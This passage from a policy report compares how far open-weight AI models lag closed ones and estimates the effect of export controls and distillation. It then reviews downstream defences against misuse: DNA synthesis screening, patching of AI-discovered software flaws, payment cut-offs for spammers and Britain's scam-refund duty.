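The newest estimate, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an index that combines many tests on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

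The lag had been only 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so measuring it just after a release makes it look smaller. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites Epoch's average of about four months and calculates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. All of these estimates depend on the choice of tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging models from different years by one fixed set of tests, because every test reflects what mattered when it was designed.

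A score for a dangerous skill is more useful than a general score for judging misuse risk. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. After a hosted model reaches a given level of hacking skill, defenders therefore have roughly six to seven months before anyone can run a comparable model without a provider's filters.

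### Distillation

One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and fine-tunes its own model to produce similar ones, without needing the stronger model's weights.

In its January 2025 paper on its R1 model, DeepSeek measured the benefit by training the same smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, in two ways. The model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition after fine-tuning on examples that R1 had helped to produce, and 47.0% after training by trial and error.

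Distillation therefore works, but people disagree about how much Chinese developers have gained from American models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. When *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek said that it had not done so deliberately, but that web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Even proof of copying would not show how much of DeepSeek's progress depended on it.

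Heavy reliance on distillation would explain the longer lag in cybersecurity, because the leading providers block many of the answers that a rival would want to copy. But Chinese developers could also have put less effort into hacking skills.

Export controls on weights would do little about distillation, since a developer only has to buy access to a model and train on its answers. Providers of hosted models are better placed to stop it, by looking for accounts that collect answers on a large scale. Such accounts are difficult to find when a developer spreads its questions over many of them, and stricter checks would affect ordinary customers who send a lot of requests.

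### Estimating the delay

The benefit of these export controls is how much later a country reaches a given capability than it would have without them. They shouldn't be judged by whether China has advanced AI, because it already does.

A rough calculation shows how much delay a shortage of compute might cause. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If one developer has *R* times as much computing power as another, and the second can catch up only through better methods, then

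delay in months ≈ 8 × log₂ *R*.

The formula gives a delay of about 30 months for the 14-fold gap in computing power between Colossus 2 and Horinger. The measured lag of the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months. The formula would give that lag if the leader had only 1.3 times as much computing power.

The eight-month figure is uncertain, with a range of about 5 to 14 months, but even five months would give a delay of 19 months. Something else must account for most of the difference. Chinese developers may train on rented or smuggled chips, in which case Horinger would be a poor guide to what they have. They may have needed less computing because they used distillation or methods that American researchers published. American companies also use much of their capacity to serve customers, and the tests may overstate the Chinese models' abilities.

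The November rule on rented chips could help to separate these explanations. Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or face future restrictions. If Grunewald's estimate is right and the United States cut off all the smuggled and rented chips, China would lose almost half of its AI compute. By the same formula, that would eventually lengthen the lag by as much as eight months.

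Comparing Chinese developers with each other would be a better test than the whole country's lag alone, because newly licensed H200s may arrive at the same time. If compute limits these developers, those that relied most on rented chips should fall behind those that own theirs. Researchers would need to know which chips each company trained on, and how many of the 879,868 approved chips it received. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute without such information, and suggests requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

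Providers of hosted models could test the effect of distillation in a similar way. When they close accounts that a developer has used to collect answers, they could record which subjects the questions covered and check whether the developer's next model improves more slowly in those subjects than in others. The result would be more convincing if several providers pooled their records, because a developer that loses access to one model can send the same questions to another.

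## Do defences against the end harm hold up in biology, software and payments?

The case for downstream defence depends on attackers needing something besides the model, such as physical DNA, an unpatched software flaw or an account to receive stolen money. DNA suppliers, software maintainers and banks have tried to keep these from attackers for years, so their records are evidence of how well downstream defence works.

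### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A laboratory that wants a particular piece of DNA usually sends the sequence, written in a four-letter alphabet, to a company that makes the molecule and posts it to the lab.

DNA companies can check both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of controlled pathogens and toxins and flags it if it is similar enough, as *Beyond sequence similarity* explains. A specialist can then review the flagged order. A match alone doesn't show bad intent, because vaccine researchers also order parts of dangerous viruses. The company also checks that the customer and their institution exist and have a legitimate use for the DNA.

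Like perceptual hashing of images, the order check finds close matches to items on a list. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether it also recognises harmful proteins that AI tools have redesigned. In an early trial with one toxin, nearly all the redesigned sequences passed screening at four companies, according to The Tech (2025). The makers of the screening tools then updated their software, which afterwards caught an average of 97% of the redesigned sequences rated most likely to work in computer predictions, according to *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

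The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first is for a single toxin and the second is an average over several tools, any one of which could still be weak. But the update closed most of a large gap within two years of the first trial.

The gap may not stay closed. Thirteen researchers, including staff of two large DNA suppliers and several makers of screening software, revisited the problem in July 2026 in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that screening will keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, although advances in protein design will gradually weaken it. One proposed successor would screen proteins by their predicted function instead of by what they resemble, starting with toxins.

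The more immediate problem is that companies can choose not to screen. An industry consortium has had a voluntary standard since 2009, according to *ADAPT*, and several governments have issued guidance or proposed laws. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a 2024 American framework that leaves a gap outside federally funded research. A May 2025 executive order asked officials to add enforcement to the framework and plan to close the gap.

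American sellers still had no general duty to screen in January 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The group cites tests in which several companies shipped fragments of listed viruses without asking the buyer any questions. A bill before the US Congress would give the Commerce Department a year to require sellers to screen orders and customers. AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the bill since its introduction on 29 January. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would set similar rules, but The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that buyers could easily get around a patchwork of state laws.

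Laboratories can also make DNA on a benchtop machine without placing an order. American policy has encouraged, but not required, the makers of these machines to screen their customers, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). Free screening software that runs on such machines already exists, which weakens the argument that mandatory screening would cost too much.

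Better screening software does little about suppliers that don't use it. Suppose 19 of 20 suppliers screen their orders and catch 97% of the dangerous ones. Screening would then stop 92% of attackers who picked a supplier at random, but none of those who found the one that doesn't screen.

Biological attacks are too rare to judge a new rule by counting them before and after it. A regulator could instead place undercover orders with every supplier, using harmless test sequences that the screening software ought to flag, and publish how many arrived. Even if none of 100 orders arrived, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 orders.

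### Finding, fixing and installing

Repairing a software flaw takes three steps. Somebody finds it and tells the maintainer, usually keeping the details private for about 90 days, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic* explains. The maintainer writes and releases a repair, called a patch. Then everybody who uses the software has to install it. Until they do, attackers can exploit the flaw, and the patch itself can help them find it.

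AI has greatly sped up the search for software flaws. The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck credits AI with most of the surge and says that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If that share holds, the number of exploited flaws has risen from under 700 to about 1,400. The number of attacks may have changed by more or less than that, because criminals can use one flaw against a single company or against thousands.

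Anthropic keeps the best public record of what happens to software flaws after they are discovered. Its Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives selected organisations vetted access to the Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and lists its findings in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the reported flaws.

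Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure of 12% on its own dashboard, with 629 patched out of 5,087 reported by 2 November. The two sources also differ on the speed of patching. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 15 new fixes in the ledger since September. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard's patched total rose by 208 from the 421 that Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity, who does VulnCheck's counting, wonders whether anyone reviews the ledger properly.

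Even at the dashboard's faster pace of about 90 patches a month, maintainers would need roughly four years to clear the 4,458 remaining flaws, assuming Anthropic reported no more and every one needed a patch.

VulnCheck also makes patching look slower than it is by comparing the 217 fixes with all 37,966 of Anthropic's findings. Most of those findings had not reached a maintainer, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. Large companies can fix flaws much faster than volunteers. By May, Anthropic was reporting that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

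Open-source software has too few people to check findings as well as to write patches. Anthropic says its bottleneck is human capacity to validate findings. In October it launched a free scanning service for projects that sign up (Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026)). VulnCheck criticises the service for shifting the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used file-transfer tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Severity ratings are unreliable too. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers called only 51.3% high or critical. Volunteers who followed Claude's ratings could spend much of their time on the wrong flaws.

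Neither count shows whether users installed the patches, and Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed. VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting two of the 442 flaws whose public records credit Anthropic. At the usual exploitation rate of 1.4%, there would be about six. Patches may have arrived in time, or attackers may have found these flaws less useful or not yet got round to exploiting them.

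Researchers could test whether faster discovery makes people safer by following a random sample of flaws and recording when half of the affected computers were patched and when the first attack came. Anthropic could also offer its scanner to projects in random order and pay for extra maintainers at some of them. If attackers exploited fewer flaws only in the projects with extra maintainers, a shortage of maintainers would be the main obstacle. The experiment would need thousands of flaws, since attackers exploit so few of them.

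### Cutting off the spammers' banks

Spammers could replace a blocked website cheaply but had more trouble finding a new bank. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) followed the links in spam for medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and software to the shops behind them, and placed orders to see which banks received the money. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for 95% of the spam-advertised goods, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011). The Azerbaijani bank processed over 60% of the researchers' purchases, according to ICIR, a research centre in Berkeley.

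*Priceless*, a 2012 paper by Damon McCoy and colleagues, examines the effects of cutting off payments to sellers. Brand owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks, which pressed the banks to close the sellers' accounts. The campaign badly disrupted sales of counterfeit software. Pharmacy sellers were more persistent, moving to other banks and vetting customers to keep investigators out.

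Another project by some of the same researchers shows how quickly spammers can recover from a purely technical block. Twitter used a classifier to suspend fake accounts that merchants were selling in bulk. Immediately afterwards, 90% of newly bought accounts were suspended on arrival, but two weeks later the figure was 50%, according to lecture slides from ICIR. Sellers can create new accounts far more easily than they can arrange a new bank.

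Payment pressure worked on spam because buyers paid by card and only a few banks would serve the sellers. It is weaker against businesses that can switch to cryptocurrency, as some sites that sell sexual deepfakes have done.

### Britain's duty to refund scam victims

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal persuades the victim to send the money. The real customer logs in with the right password, so the usual security checks don't help. Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Previously, receiving banks generally paid nothing, which gave them little financial reason to look for accounts that criminals used.

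The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which covers the first year. It found that the value of scams over Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year.

| Measure | Before the duty | After it began |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | About 39,600 | About 34,700 |
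| Scam losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |

The regulator's figure for refunds is higher, at 88% over 18 months (PSR (2026)), but it excludes claims that the scheme does not cover, such as international payments.

The duty applied to all banks at once, so there is no comparison group. Losses were also falling before it began. According to Payment Expert (2026), they were £145 million in the first half of 2024, 18% lower than a year earlier. But banks had known the final rules since December 2023 and may have acted early.

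Differences between banks are better evidence that the duty worked. The five banks with the highest rates of scam money received relative to their size had the most to lose under the new rule, and they cut those rates by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. Some of this difference could be chance, since unusually high rates tend to fall anyway, but a fall of 94% is hard to explain that way.

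It is less clear whether the duty was worth its cost. Banks spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier then adds £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported and subtracts £39 million for the rise in losses from international scams, which the duty doesn't cover. The result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The subtraction assumes that the duty caused the whole international rise, and neither adjustment allows for the growth in fraud that might have happened without the duty.

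### The newest fraud figures

Losses now seem to be rising again. They reached £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier, and the number of cases rose 25% to 138,345, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The figures come from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, which had already reported an increase for 2025.

Frontier attributes the 2025 increase to how scams are dated. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier counts it when the victim pays. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the 2025 claims concerned payments made before the duty began.

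That explanation fits the 2026 figures less well, because about 69% of the cases were purchase scams, in which victims pay for goods or services that never arrive and usually notice fairly soon. The rise in cases therefore probably reflects new fraud, although purchase scams accounted for only £66 million of the losses.

The share of this fraud that involves AI is unknown. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026) cites UK Finance's view that AI has made it easier for criminals to get started. In UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the security company BioCatch reports a 62% rise in scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports over 220,000 cases in a national fraud database in the first half of 2026, a record for the first half of a year. Neither figure separates scams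 that used AI from the rest, and victims can seldom tell whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Banks complain that they alone have to refund victims. In the first half of 2026, 58% of cases began on online platforms and 16% on phone networks. Critics call the scheme an "expensive refund mechanism", according to Payment Expert's *UK's APP fraud rules branded an 'expensive refund mechanism'* (2026). Banks would clearly benefit from sharing the bill, but their argument also fits the principle of the cheapest cost avoider, because removing one fraudulent advert could prevent hundreds of payments that banks would otherwise have to examine separately. In one trial, sharing the banks' intelligence with a large platform increased its detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%.

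Repeating Frontier's analysis for 2026, by payment date, would show whether the early gains lasted. The analysis should include international and cryptocurrency payments, so that it counts scams that moved to those channels. Parliament could also make platforms pay part of the refund for one type of scam before the others. If that type then fell faster than the others, that would support extending the duty to them.

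### When one failure is too many

| | DNA screening | Software patching | Scam refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate | Every DNA supplier and maker of benchtop machines | Thousands of maintainers and everyone who installs their software | Every bank in the payment system |
| Who pays | Mostly suppliers | Maintainers, often volunteers, and users | Banks, split equally |
| Speed of adaptation | Within two years for the AI-related update | Days to years | Banks can change checks at any time, but covering new payment types takes a new rule |
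| Is one failure tolerable? | No, if it could start an epidemic | Often, but not in a hospital or power grid | Usually, because a bank can refund the money |

A success rate that would be excellent in payments can be inadequate in biology. If banks had stopped 97% of the £460 million that British consumers lost to these scams in 2023, about £14 million would have remained, and the banks could have refunded it. A refund repairs most of the financial harm, though it doesn't remove the victim's distress. If DNA suppliers stop 97% of dangerous orders, one of the remaining 3% could still lead to an epidemic.

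The British duty also gave receiving banks a reason to act by making them pay when they failed. DNA suppliers have a weaker incentive, because a supplier that skips the checks saves money while other people bear most of the risk. Open-source volunteers need money or help, since a fine would not give them more time to write patches.

Banks also learn about their failures sooner than DNA suppliers do. Most scams eventually produce a complaint and a bill, so a bank can see which checks failed and change them. A DNA supplier that ships a dangerous order may hear nothing until people fall ill. Researchers found the gap in screening through tests, not because of an attack. Suppliers will need such tests regularly because they get so little other feedback.
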